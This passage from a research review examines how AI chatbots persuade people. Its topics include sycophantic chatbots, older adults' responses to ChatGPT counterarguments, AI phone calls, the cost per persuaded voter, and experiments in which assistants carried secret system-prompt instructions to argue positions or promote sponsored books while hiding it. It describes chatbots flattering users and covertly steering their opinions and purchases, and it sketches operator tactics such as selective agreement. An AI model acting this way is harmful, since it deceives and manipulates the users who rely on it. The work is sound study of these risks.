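Warm chatbots did change one belief. After a month of use, people's agreement that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings was 4.9 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones. Most still thought that AI was not conscious, and a single conversation had made no detectable difference a month later. The warm chatbots had talked as if they had feelings, without setting out to argue that AI is conscious, and some users drew a conclusion about AI in general. An operator might use the same method to spread other beliefs that a chatbot can convey through its manner. It is harder to see how a friendly tone could convey a view on pension reform. The trial measured attachment, wellbeing and ideas about AI, so it does not show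 whether people take political arguments more seriously from a chatbot they see as a friend.

### Chatbots that agree

Sycophancy has clearer effects on judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong by the forum. In 51 per cent of cases, the models responded that the writer was not in the wrong.

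The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that did not endorse their actions. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted their chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were keener to use it again. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of its influence.

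These results cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of pushback. A chatbot that declines to endorse someone's behaviour may make them doubt themselves, which would widen the gap even if flattery did nothing. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with both a challenging one and a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found therefore probably came from the comparison chatbot, though the two teams asked about different things.

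The sycophantic chatbot gave people stronger intentions to act on its advice than the neutral one. Those intentions did not grow over the three weeks, whereas intentions to act on advice rose over five days in *Tailored to you*. Of the measures Ibrahim and colleagues took after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood increased over time. Kirk and colleagues found that a similar feeling declined over a month. Repeated use doesn't seem to deepen every kind of trust, and willingness to take advice may level off early.

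Ibrahim and colleagues also looked at users' relationships with other people, who might correct what a flattering chatbot says. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked a problem over with a sycophantic chatbot felt less need to discuss it further. The effects are small, but they suggest that some people might hear fewer second opinions even if they see their friends just as often.

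Companies have a commercial reason to offer chatbots that flatter users. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

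### Whether flattery can change a view

Flattery alone is a poor way to steer a population because it confirms what each person already thinks. To change people's views, an operator has to use the goodwill that flattery earns to do more than agree with them.

A chatbot could flatter users first and try to persuade them later. Users who have heard for weeks that their instincts are sound might be more receptive when it finally disagrees. But their trust may depend on the chatbot agreeing with them. Many people preferred the sycophantic chatbot because it was easy to talk to, and it would no longer be easy once it argued with them. In the lottery experiment described earlier, people trusted ChatGPT more than human advisers but did not give more to charity as a result. None of these trials tested a chatbot that flattered people and then disagreed with one of their opinions. Velez and colleagues'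 eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary use had little effect on political views, which is a reason to doubt that familiarity with a chatbot is enough. The approach seems more promising on subjects where the user has no opinion yet, because the chatbot can take a position without contradicting them.

A chatbot could also agree selectively, since many people have mixed feelings about politics. If someone disliked both high fuel prices and dirty air, an oil company's chatbot could agree warmly about fuel prices and change the subject when the user mentioned pollution. The user would hear only sincere-sounding support for things they already believed. Treating everyone this way could push many people in the same direction, as soft control requires, without openly contradicting anyone. The sycophantic chatbots in these experiments affirmed whatever the user thought, so the results don't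 show how well selective agreement would work. The chatbot would also find little to agree with when a user's views all opposed the position it was promoting.

Flattery could also help an actor who only needs existing supporters to act. In the petition experiments, chatbots won most of their extra signatures from people who already agreed, and a sycophantic chatbot strengthens people's intentions to act on its advice. A party could have its chatbot praise supporters' judgement and remind them to vote, while flattering opponents just as warmly without mentioning the election.

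## Older adults and differences between groups

The averages in these experiments don't show whether some groups are much easier to persuade than others. An operator who knew of such a group could concentrate on it and get more influence from the same number of conversations. Older people are an obvious candidate because some mental abilities decline with age and, in many democracies, they vote more than the young. The only direct evidence on them is one small Japanese experiment. The larger trials mostly measured other differences, such as what people already knew and believed.

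### Two trolley dilemmas in Kobe

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 students aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. On the first day, participants took the full WAIS-IV, an intelligence test whose ten parts cover verbal knowledge, reasoning about shapes, short-term memory and speed. On the second day, they judged two moral dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

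Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), then rated their confidence and how difficult they found the judgement. The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case for the opposite answer. The team had prepared four texts with GPT-4o, one for each side of each dilemma. Each text gave arguments from five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals. Participants read the text aloud and then rated the sacrifice again.

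Initially, 65 per cent of participants accepted the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 27 per cent accepted it in the footbridge dilemma. After the counterargument, roughly a third moved to the other side of the scale in each dilemma. The table gives the rates by age, with a simple 95 per cent interval for each difference between age groups, calculated from participant counts.

| Dilemma | Students who reversed | Older adults who reversed | Gap | Plausible range for the gap |
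|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% (13 of 56) | 39% (29 of 74) | 16 points | about 0 to 32 |
| Footbridge | 32% (18 of 56) | 41% (30 of 74) | 8 points | about −8 to 24 |

The 16-point gap in the switch dilemma amounts to only about a dozen people. In the older group, 29 people changed sides, and 17 would have done so at the students' rate. The range for the footbridge dilemma includes zero, so that result is compatible with students being more persuadable.

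Tamura and colleagues' main analysis combined the two dilemmas and gave a p-value of .08 for age. If age made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100. Researchers usually want that figure below 5, and the team had not registered its analysis in advance. The study was also too small to settle the matter. The team calculated that the study had a good chance of detecting a gap about as large as the one between 50 and 78 per cent. For the same chance of detecting a smaller gap in one dilemma, a study would need around 130 people in each age group if the gap were 16 points, and around 500 in each group if it were 8.

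The groups differed more clearly in how far their ratings moved. Older people's ratings moved significantly further than students' in the switch dilemma, though not in the footbridge dilemma. This measure can show differences that the reversal rate misses, since someone who moves from 1 to 3 has softened a lot without changing sides. But it does not include direction, so people who moved away from ChatGPT's argument, or who simply answered a little differently the second time, also counted as having changed.

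The experiment had no control group that answered the dilemmas twice without seeing an argument in between, so it can't show how much of the age gap was inconsistency. People often answer hard questions inconsistently, and a change from 3 to 4 counts as a full reversal. If 10 per cent of students and 20 per cent of older people would have switched sides anyway, 10 of the 16 points would have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The lack of a control group seems a more serious problem for the age comparison than the modest sample.

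The experiment also had no counterargument written by a person, so it cannot show that ChatGPT was unusually good at changing minds. In the British contest described earlier, between 24 and 34 per cent of opponents changed sides after talking with a human persuader. The rates in Kobe are similar, although a policy debate and a trolley dilemma are too different for a close comparison. Tamura and colleagues compared their rates with earlier findings that people typically give other people's advice a weight of only 20 to 30 per cent. We can learn little from that comparison, because the weight measures how far an average person moves towards the advice, whereas a reversal rate is the share of people who cross a midpoint.

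### Saving effort or changing one's mind

Tamura and colleagues attribute the age difference to cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental effort. Earlier research found that older adults rely on reminders more than younger adults do. On this account, an older person facing a hard moral question might adopt ChatGPT's reasoning to avoid working the problem out alone.

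The same Kobe group had already studied how chatbots can help older adults. Tamura and colleagues cite its 2025 paper led by Sayaka Ishibashi, *Preference-Aligned Options from Generative AI*, for the finding that looking up information with a language model can make decisions feel less difficult to older adults. Someone choosing a care home may well be better off with a short list that suits them than with forty brochures. The risk is that whoever runs the chatbot also decides what goes on the list. The finding is evidence that chatbots can be useful to older people, but it only suggests a possible concern about control, because a decision can feel easier without anyone having steered it.

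The prediction from offloading is not very firm. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that older people's wish to save effort could also make them less likely to change their answers, because keeping a first answer is easier than weighing a counterargument. They predicted the opposite because offloading gave a more direct link between cognitive decline and the use of a chatbot's arguments. Because offloading could have explained either result, finding one of them gives it only limited support.

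The cognitive tests provide some support. In the footbridge dilemma, the 30 older people who reversed their judgement scored lower than the other 44 on nine of the ten parts of the test. On repeating strings of digits, for example, they averaged 23.7 against 26.2. These are raw scores, so the difference could arise just because the oldest participants both scored lower and changed their minds more. A further analysis makes that less likely, because it used IQ, which is scored relative to people of the same age. In that analysis, people with an IQ 15 points lower had about two and a half times the odds of reversing.

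However, the link with cognitive ability and the effect of age appeared in different dilemmas. Older people changed more than students mainly in the switch dilemma, where the older people who reversed did no worse on the cognitive tests than those who didn't. In the footbridge dilemma, where test scores were linked to reversing, the two age groups changed by similar amounts. If declining abilities were the reason older people changed more, both patterns should have appeared in the same dilemma. The footbridge result could also be partly chance. Of the four overall comparisons of test scores, one for each age group in each dilemma, only this one reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did so narrowly.

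Reasonable updating is a simpler explanation for at least some of the reversals. A person who has never thought about trolley dilemmas gives a first answer, hears five considerations on the other side and decides they are good. These dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so changing an answer is no more a mistake than keeping it. Tamura and colleagues make this point and acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish sensible updating from offloading, conformity or undue persuasion.

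The individual differences fit updating fairly well. People who found the judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it in both dilemmas, and people with little confidence in their first answer were more likely to reverse it in the switch dilemma. This is sensible, since someone who is unsure has more to learn from a new argument. General trust in AI made no detectable difference. If participants had simply deferred to the AI, those who trusted AI most should have deferred most. But a person can offload a problem onto an argument without trusting AI in general, so this result doesn't rule out offloading.

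An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the quality of the arguments. People who are updating should accept strong arguments and reject weak ones, while people who are saving effort should be less able to tell them apart. Landes and others, in their work on moral advice, propose an explanation in between, in which people check an AI's answer for obvious errors and accept it if it seems good enough. If older adults with lower scores check less thoroughly, an operator could get bad arguments past them more easily. The Kobe experiment did not test this because it used only arguments that were meant to be good.

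ChatGPT may have moved older adults further in the switch dilemma because its arguments matched their values, an explanation that has little to do with cognitive ageing. Most participants had accepted the sacrifice in that dilemma, so most of them then read arguments against sacrificing anyone. Earlier research suggests that older adults give more weight to moral rules against such sacrifices. A text arguing for the sacrifice might have moved them less.

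Participants also sat with an experimenter, who repeated their answer back to them, showed them an objection and asked again. Some may have taken this as a hint that their answer was wrong. The team evidently saw this risk, because it told participants afterwards that the AI had not determined their judgement to be wrong. A retired person invited to a university may be more inclined than a student to oblige by changing their answer. This is a guess, but the design does not rule it out.

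### Age and familiarity with chatbots

Before the experiment, 84 per cent of the students had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT (all but nine), compared with 12 per cent of the older adults (nine people). Older participants may have been more impressed by text appearing on the screen because it was new to them. If so, the effect would fade as they got used to it.

Tamura and colleagues tried to separate age from experience statistically. With prior use, confidence and the other measures held constant, older people had 4.6 times the odds of reversing their answer in the switch dilemma, and prior use made no clear difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that older people reversed more because the technology was new to them. But the plausible range for the odds ratio is wide, from 1.4 to 15.5, and few people in either age group differed from their peers in prior use, which limits how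 well the analysis can separate age from experience. The adjusted ratio is also more than twice the unadjusted one, probably in part because the older adults were more confident in their first answers. More confident people generally changed their answers less, so the older adults changed theirs more often than their confidence would suggest.

The older sample was also unusual in having an average IQ of 116, against 100 for people of the same age. Almost half had at least a four-year university degree, and nobody reported a history of dementia. If people with lower IQ scores are easier to persuade, a typical group of people in their seventies would have changed more than this one did. The recorded video may also have been less persuasive than a live chatbot that could answer objections. For both reasons, the experiment could understate ChatGPT's influence on older adults, though it could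 also overstate that influence because there was no control group.

Even if older people are easier to persuade, they may be harder to reach. If a chatbot could persuade only people who already used one, the Kobe figures for the switch dilemma suggest that it would change the minds of roughly 20 per cent of the students (84 per cent of 23 per cent) and 5 per cent of the older adults (12 per cent of 39 per cent). Zaller similarly argued that people who follow politics receive more messages but resist more of them. The gap will narrow as more older people start using chatbots, and an operator can also use AI to phone those who don't.

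### Voice calls to 4,300 Americans

Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues tested persuasion by phone in an experiment published in *PNAS* in 2026. They recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 (Dolan 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*). An AI caller with a male or female voice talked with each person about government spending on either national defence or aid to the poor. Before the call, participants answered three questions on each subject, including whether spending should rise or fall, and the team combined the answers into one score.

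Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study, describes calls that lasted two or three minutes and used 14 artificial voices with various accents. Software turned the participant's speech into text, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and the voice read it out. The caller first asked for the person's view and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI, though the caller did not say so during the call.

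The calls moved people towards the caller's position on average, and male and female voices were about equally persuasive, so an operator would apparently gain little from choosing one over the other. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary on the website of Busby's lab, describes "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but Век calls the penalty small and says it came from an exploratory analysis of separate groups, which needs further testing. The more cautious reading seems safer, because dividing participants by voice, topic and position can easily produce one odd result by chance.

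Women changed their views more than men. The researchers could randomly assign the caller's voice but not the listener's sex, so this result does not show that being a woman makes someone easier to persuade. Women in the sample may have started with less extreme or less certain views on the two topics. People also changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor. That comparison is more reliable because the researchers assigned the topics at random, but it covers only two topics and might not apply to others.

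The study was about gender, so it adds little on whether older people are easier to persuade. It is relevant to them mainly because it shows that an AI can hold a persuasive conversation with someone who only has to answer the phone. However, the participants had agreed to take part, and many people of any age would hang up on an unexpected call about the defence budget from a voice they didn't know.

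### What people already know and think

The large British trials have enough participants to compare groups properly, but they do not directly answer the question about age. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders and divided the people being persuaded into 49 subgroups, based on 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of these subgroups, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only two characteristics clearly changed the size of the lead.

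| Characteristic before the conversation | AI's lead at the 25th percentile | AI's lead at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the position | 8.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Knowledge of the issue | 7.0 points | 5.4 points |

These figures measure how much more persuasive the AI was than a human, not how easily it persuaded each group. Suppose an AI moves one group 20 points and a human moves it 14, while in another group the figures are 10 and 4. The AI leads by 6 points in both groups, but it moves the first twice as far. So a steady lead across demographic groups doesn't rule out large differences in how easily the AI persuades young and old people. The article gives no separate figure for older people.

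The researchers mention that the result for prior attitude may partly reflect the limits of the scale, because people who already agree have little room to move. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that the AI itself moved opponents further than the average participant. This pattern would suit an operator who wants to win over opponents, but it is a problem for one who already has many supporters, because the operator can gain little more from them except action.

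The result for knowledge fits the evidence that chatbots persuade by supplying many claims, since people who have followed an issue for years will have heard more of those claims before. The difference is only 1.6 points, though, so the AI still had a clear lead among fairly knowledgeable people. Because knowledge was not randomly assigned, it may also stand in for something else, such as interest in politics or firmness of opinion. An experiment could test whether informing the public protects it by giving a randomly chosen group a balanced briefing the day before the conversation.

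The findings on confidence in Kobe and knowledge in Britain may be related. Both suggest that people are easier to persuade on questions they have not settled, as do the weaker effects on well-known presidential candidates. If so, an older person might be hard to shift on a party they have supported for fifty years but easy to shift on AI regulation. An operator looking for persuadable people would then do better to focus on the choice of issue than on age.

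### People whom the studies leave out

Most of the participants in these experiments were British or American adults who take surveys for money. The British trials recruited fluent English speakers aged 18 or over. The election experiments covered the United States, Canada and Poland, as Vargiu and Nai note, and the Kobe study had 130 participants in Japan. These studies provide almost no evidence about children and teenagers, who may use chatbots for homework and company long before they can vote. They also provide very little about people with dementia, people over 85, and people who would never agree to discuss politics with a machine.

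The gap in countries studied may matter more for soft control than the gap in ages. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps such as WhatsApp, where an AI could join existing conversations. None of the large trials took place in either country. Their results might not carry over, and it is hard to guess whether they would overstate or understate AI's persuasiveness there. A chatbot may argue less well, and so be less convincing, in a language for which its developers had little text, such as Maithili. But its users may also have fewer newspapers and websites in their own language to check its claims against.

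## Covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use

Outside an experiment, someone has to get people to listen to a chatbot's argument. A campaign can pay for their attention, while a company with a popular chatbot can wait for a suitable moment to make the argument in conversations people are already having. Researchers have estimated the cost of the first approach and tested the second over eight weeks.

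### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a campaign would have to spend to get voters to talk to a chatbot and change their minds. In two survey experiments, chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people about as well as videos of human advocates. In the first, the chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that remained five weeks later, and the paper uses those 5 points to estimate costs.

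The team assumed that advertisements would have a much smaller effect in real life than in a survey, because viewers at home can look away. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain in a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. The team used the lowest, so a video that persuades 5 people in 100 in a survey would persuade 1 in 2,000 on YouTube. At 5 cents a view, each persuaded voter would cost $100.

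To estimate the chatbot's cost, the researchers bought advertisements from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations. They also tried offering people $1 to take part, and calculated the cost of recruiting on Prolific.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
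| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbots cost less only because the team assumed that chatbots keep all of their survey effect in real life, while advertisements keep a hundredth of theirs. If advertisements kept 14 per cent, the experts' median answer, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than any of the chatbots. Some difference is reasonable, since a person typing replies is probably paying attention. But in the Meta figures, a conversation counts as fully effective even if the user typed only one message, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overstating what chatbots achieve.

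Newer models would improve the chatbots' figures somewhat. In the August 2025 experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about one and a half times as persuasive as an advertisement on the same tuition policy. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the range would fall to between $32 and $49. The version of the cost study that appeared in a journal in 2026 still gives $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

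Few people are willing to talk to the chatbot, which is a bigger obstacle than the price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. The team estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues for this reason that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

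### An assistant with a private instruction

A company that runs a popular chatbot can reach its users without paying for their attention. Velez and colleagues tested how much such a company could influence users by adding a secret instruction to the chatbot's system prompt. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT, with web search and voice conversation, and emailed invitations to almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, for a total of 4,423 participants.

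To get participants used to the assistant, the researchers paid them to use it for four weeks on tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Participants could also provide a document in which their usual chatbot described their preferences. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly over this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In August 2026, the team randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. Another 632 kept it too but had one openly persuasive conversation with a different chatbot during the final survey. The remaining 1,422, the covert group, used an assistant instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.

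The assistant had a private instruction to raise the idea only if a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It was then to explain the idea briefly and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Someone asking how to budget after losing a job might find a remark about monthly payments for everyone in otherwise ordinary advice. A second AI model checked these remarks, and the system removed a closing paragraph if the remark in it seemed forced.

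The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it relates to things people ask about anyway. An AI company might also plausibly promote it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied guaranteed payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

Even so, the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject. After five weeks, only a third had. The team then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had seen at least one mention of basic income, but the assistant had raised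 it in only about 3.4 per cent of their conversations. The researchers estimate that it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach as many people without these additions.

Most political subjects other than the economy would have been harder to introduce. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion.

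### How far opinions moved

The study's main result is an intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect across everyone assigned to persuasion, including people no persuasive message reached. If a charity posts 1,000 letters and half go to old addresses, the intent-to-treat effect is the extra money raised divided by all 1,000 letters. This is the right measure of what an operator would gain across all its users, because the operator can change the chatbot's instructions but can't make users raise the subject.

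The 2,566 people who completed the final survey answered three questions about basic income. The table shows how far they moved towards the side their chatbot had argued for, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The last column treats one question as a yes-or-no vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month.

| Treatment | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Support in a yes-or-no vote |
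|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.05 | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 0.49 | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and only when the three questions are combined. Velez and colleagues had planned to test only for movement towards the chatbot's side, and on that test chance alone would produce an effect this large about 25 times in 1,000. The covert effect on the yes-or-no vote could easily be zero. A shift of 0.05 points is about as large as the average change in people's opinions of a candidate after watching a single advertisement in the campaign research by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck.

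Despite the weak result, the models were able to persuade people. In a separate test on Prolific, openly persuasive conversations about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations when the chatbot used DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 when it used Claude Sonnet 5, the other model on offer. Both effects are well above the 0.36 in the main study. The conversations in the two studies may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that people who take surveys for money may be easier to persuade than voters recruited from the electoral roll.

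### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, partly because many people in the covert group never received an argument. Basic income could come up without an argument for the assigned side, so the researchers also counted conversations in which the assistant clearly argued that side. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points.

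If the instruction affected only the 51% of people who received an argument, its average effect of 0.034 standard deviations implies an effect of about 0.07 on those people (0.034 / 0.51). The overt effect of 0.36 is still about five times as large, so the fact that many people received no argument explains only a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. Even if every user had received an argument, covert persuasion would have had far less effect than one overt conversation.

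The second factor, the effect on those reached, could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.14, so an overt conversation could be about 2.6 times as effective as the covert messages, or many times more.

One obvious reason for the difference is that the covert messages were short. In conversations where basic income came up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Earlier experiments suggested that chatbots persuade partly by supplying many claims, and a passing remark has little room for them. The assistant also argued less forcefully against basic income than for it. When arguing against it, the assistant often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubt, and it raised the subject less often.

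Timing also favoured the overt conversation. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, but a covert message could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within 24 hours of that survey, the covert effect was larger, at 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.14 for those the messages reached. The researchers did not plan this analysis, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else. Still, fading probably explains some of the fivefold difference. If the overt effect faded as fast as the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on British policy issues, it would fall to about 0.14 after a month, twice the covert effect on everyone the messages reached. This comparison favours covert persuasion, because many of the covert messages were less than a month old.

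The team had planned a second follow-up four weeks after the first, which would have shown how fast each effect faded. They dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

Users who were predicted to get more covert arguments did get more, but they were no more persuaded. To make the prediction, the researchers took each person's conversations from the first four weeks and checked how often the private instruction would have led the assistant to raise basic income. The third of users with the highest predicted exposure later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third.

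This finding is weaker than it sounds. The average effect was 0.034 standard deviations for about 1.2 conversations per person. If each conversation added the same amount of persuasion, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. The finding is evidence against a few more remarks producing a large shift, but it doesn't show whether 20 or 30 would.

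The weekly surveys are another check on whether influence builds up. None of the seven detected an effect, and the estimates did not clearly rise over time.

### What users noticed

The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade them than the control group did, each by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The covert group was also less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, by about 0.13 and 0.14 points. Persuasion was much more obvious in the overt chat, which people rated 1.55 standard deviations higher than a chat about autumn for trying to persuade them, against 0.13 for the covert assistant.

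Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could drive users away by trying to persuade them covertly. The evidence for this is mixed. Trust in the assistant did not fall, and the covert group sent about as many messages as the others, although everyone had a reason to stay because they were paid for ten conversations a week. People who say they like a product a little less often keep using it, especially if it stores their files and preferences. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could lose a lot of money from even a small drop in satisfaction, and in this study covert persuasion caused such a drop while changing people's views very little.

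A more forceful assistant would probably lose more goodwill. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the assistant to raise basic income and generated new replies using the overt instruction. They scored both sets with a reward model, software that predicts which replies users will like. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. When the overt version happened not to mention basic income, the scores were about the same, so the overt replies seem to have scored lower because of the campaigning rather than a general decline in quality.

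Users who notice a slant may also become harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive after a short message warned people that it was politically biased against them.

### When the user raises the subject

The same platform gave a different result when users raised the subject. In July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly gave the assistant one of two instructions about social media. One told it to argue that social media benefits mental health and to avoid volunteering any harms, while the other asked for a balanced account. Both told it to conceal the instruction. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so it had almost no difficulty finding an opening.

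The slanted answers moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced ones, five times the effect of the covert remarks on basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.10. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks and fell to 0.03 after nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero.

The slanted answers mainly changed people's beliefs about harm. For example, people who received them were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, and the difference was still about 0.1 standard deviations eight weeks later. Their support for banning under-16s from social media did not measurably change. The assistant also had instructions to encourage web searches worded to find evidence of benefits, so a user who checked its sources could have found real studies that gave a lopsided picture.

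The researchers treat this test as close to an overt conversation because they told people what to talk about. But the persuasion was covert for the user, since the assistant presented its case as an ordinary answer. The test seems to be the better model of how a company could slant its chatbot in practice. If one user in five asked about a subject and the slanted answers moved each of them by 0.17 standard deviations, the average shift across all users would be 0.034 standard deviations, the same as from eight weeks of covert remarks. The assistant would not have to raise the subject in unrelated conversations.

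Shopping suits this approach because people ask a question and then decide what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20 per cent of random choices would be sponsored books. Most participants did not know about the sponsorship.

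| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The chatbots sold about a third fewer sponsored books when they hid the promotion, but only 14.6 per cent of people who used the hidden version reported any bias. Detection accuracy, a score that also depended on naming the right books, was 9.5 per cent. The chatbots often praised the sponsored books and attached warnings to the others. The warnings were more closely linked to people's choices than the praise was, but the researchers did not vary the tactics at random, so they can't be sure that the warnings influenced those choices.

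After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead, and roughly a third kept it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbots had promoted books. The drop equals about one in seven of those who had kept their book, though Salvi and colleagues call it modest.

These results do not apply directly to politics. Most people have no settled view on which of several unfamiliar novels to read, and a poor choice does them little harm. The experiment also covered only a single session, so it did not test whether the influence lasts. But it does show that a chatbot can steer the choices of people who ask it for a recommendation without most of them noticing. A voter who asks which school board candidate best fits their priorities may be in much the same position.

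### What a determined company could change

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company may struggle to persuade people effectively and without detection just by changing its chatbot's instructions. Their main experiment supports this for arguments slipped into other conversations. They also conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect. That goes further than the evidence, since slanted answers whose purpose was hidden moved opinions in their own social media test.

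Some of the main experiment's limits also mean that a real company would probably be less persuasive. The researchers deliberately chose an easy subject, basic income, and expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a major election. They also paid people to keep talking and added economic topics to create openings for persuasion. Ordinary users would have had fewer reasons to bring up anything relevant.

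Other limits of the study suggest that covert persuasion could have a larger effect than it found. The instruction allowed only one or two persuasive sentences per conversation, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. Such training could help, but in the large British study it added only a few points to effects of about 9 points, which would not close a tenfold gap. It also would not create more openings for persuasion. Participants also knew the study might expose them to persuasive information, and they answered a question about basic income every week, which may have made some of them suspicious. Users of a commercial product would have less warning.

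Twelve weeks is also a short time to get to know an assistant. People who trusted this one before the covert phase moved slightly more than those who didn't (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but that difference could easily be chance. Someone who has used the same chatbot for five years might react differently.

A company could get around the shortage of openings for persuasion by giving its chatbot a general lean to the left or right, which would affect answers on taxes, schools, crime and anything else users asked about. But people who raise politics tend to follow it closely and often have firm views already. The lean would also be visible in very many replies, so outsiders could look for it by sending the chatbot the same questions every week and comparing the answers.

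## What is known about chatbots in public use

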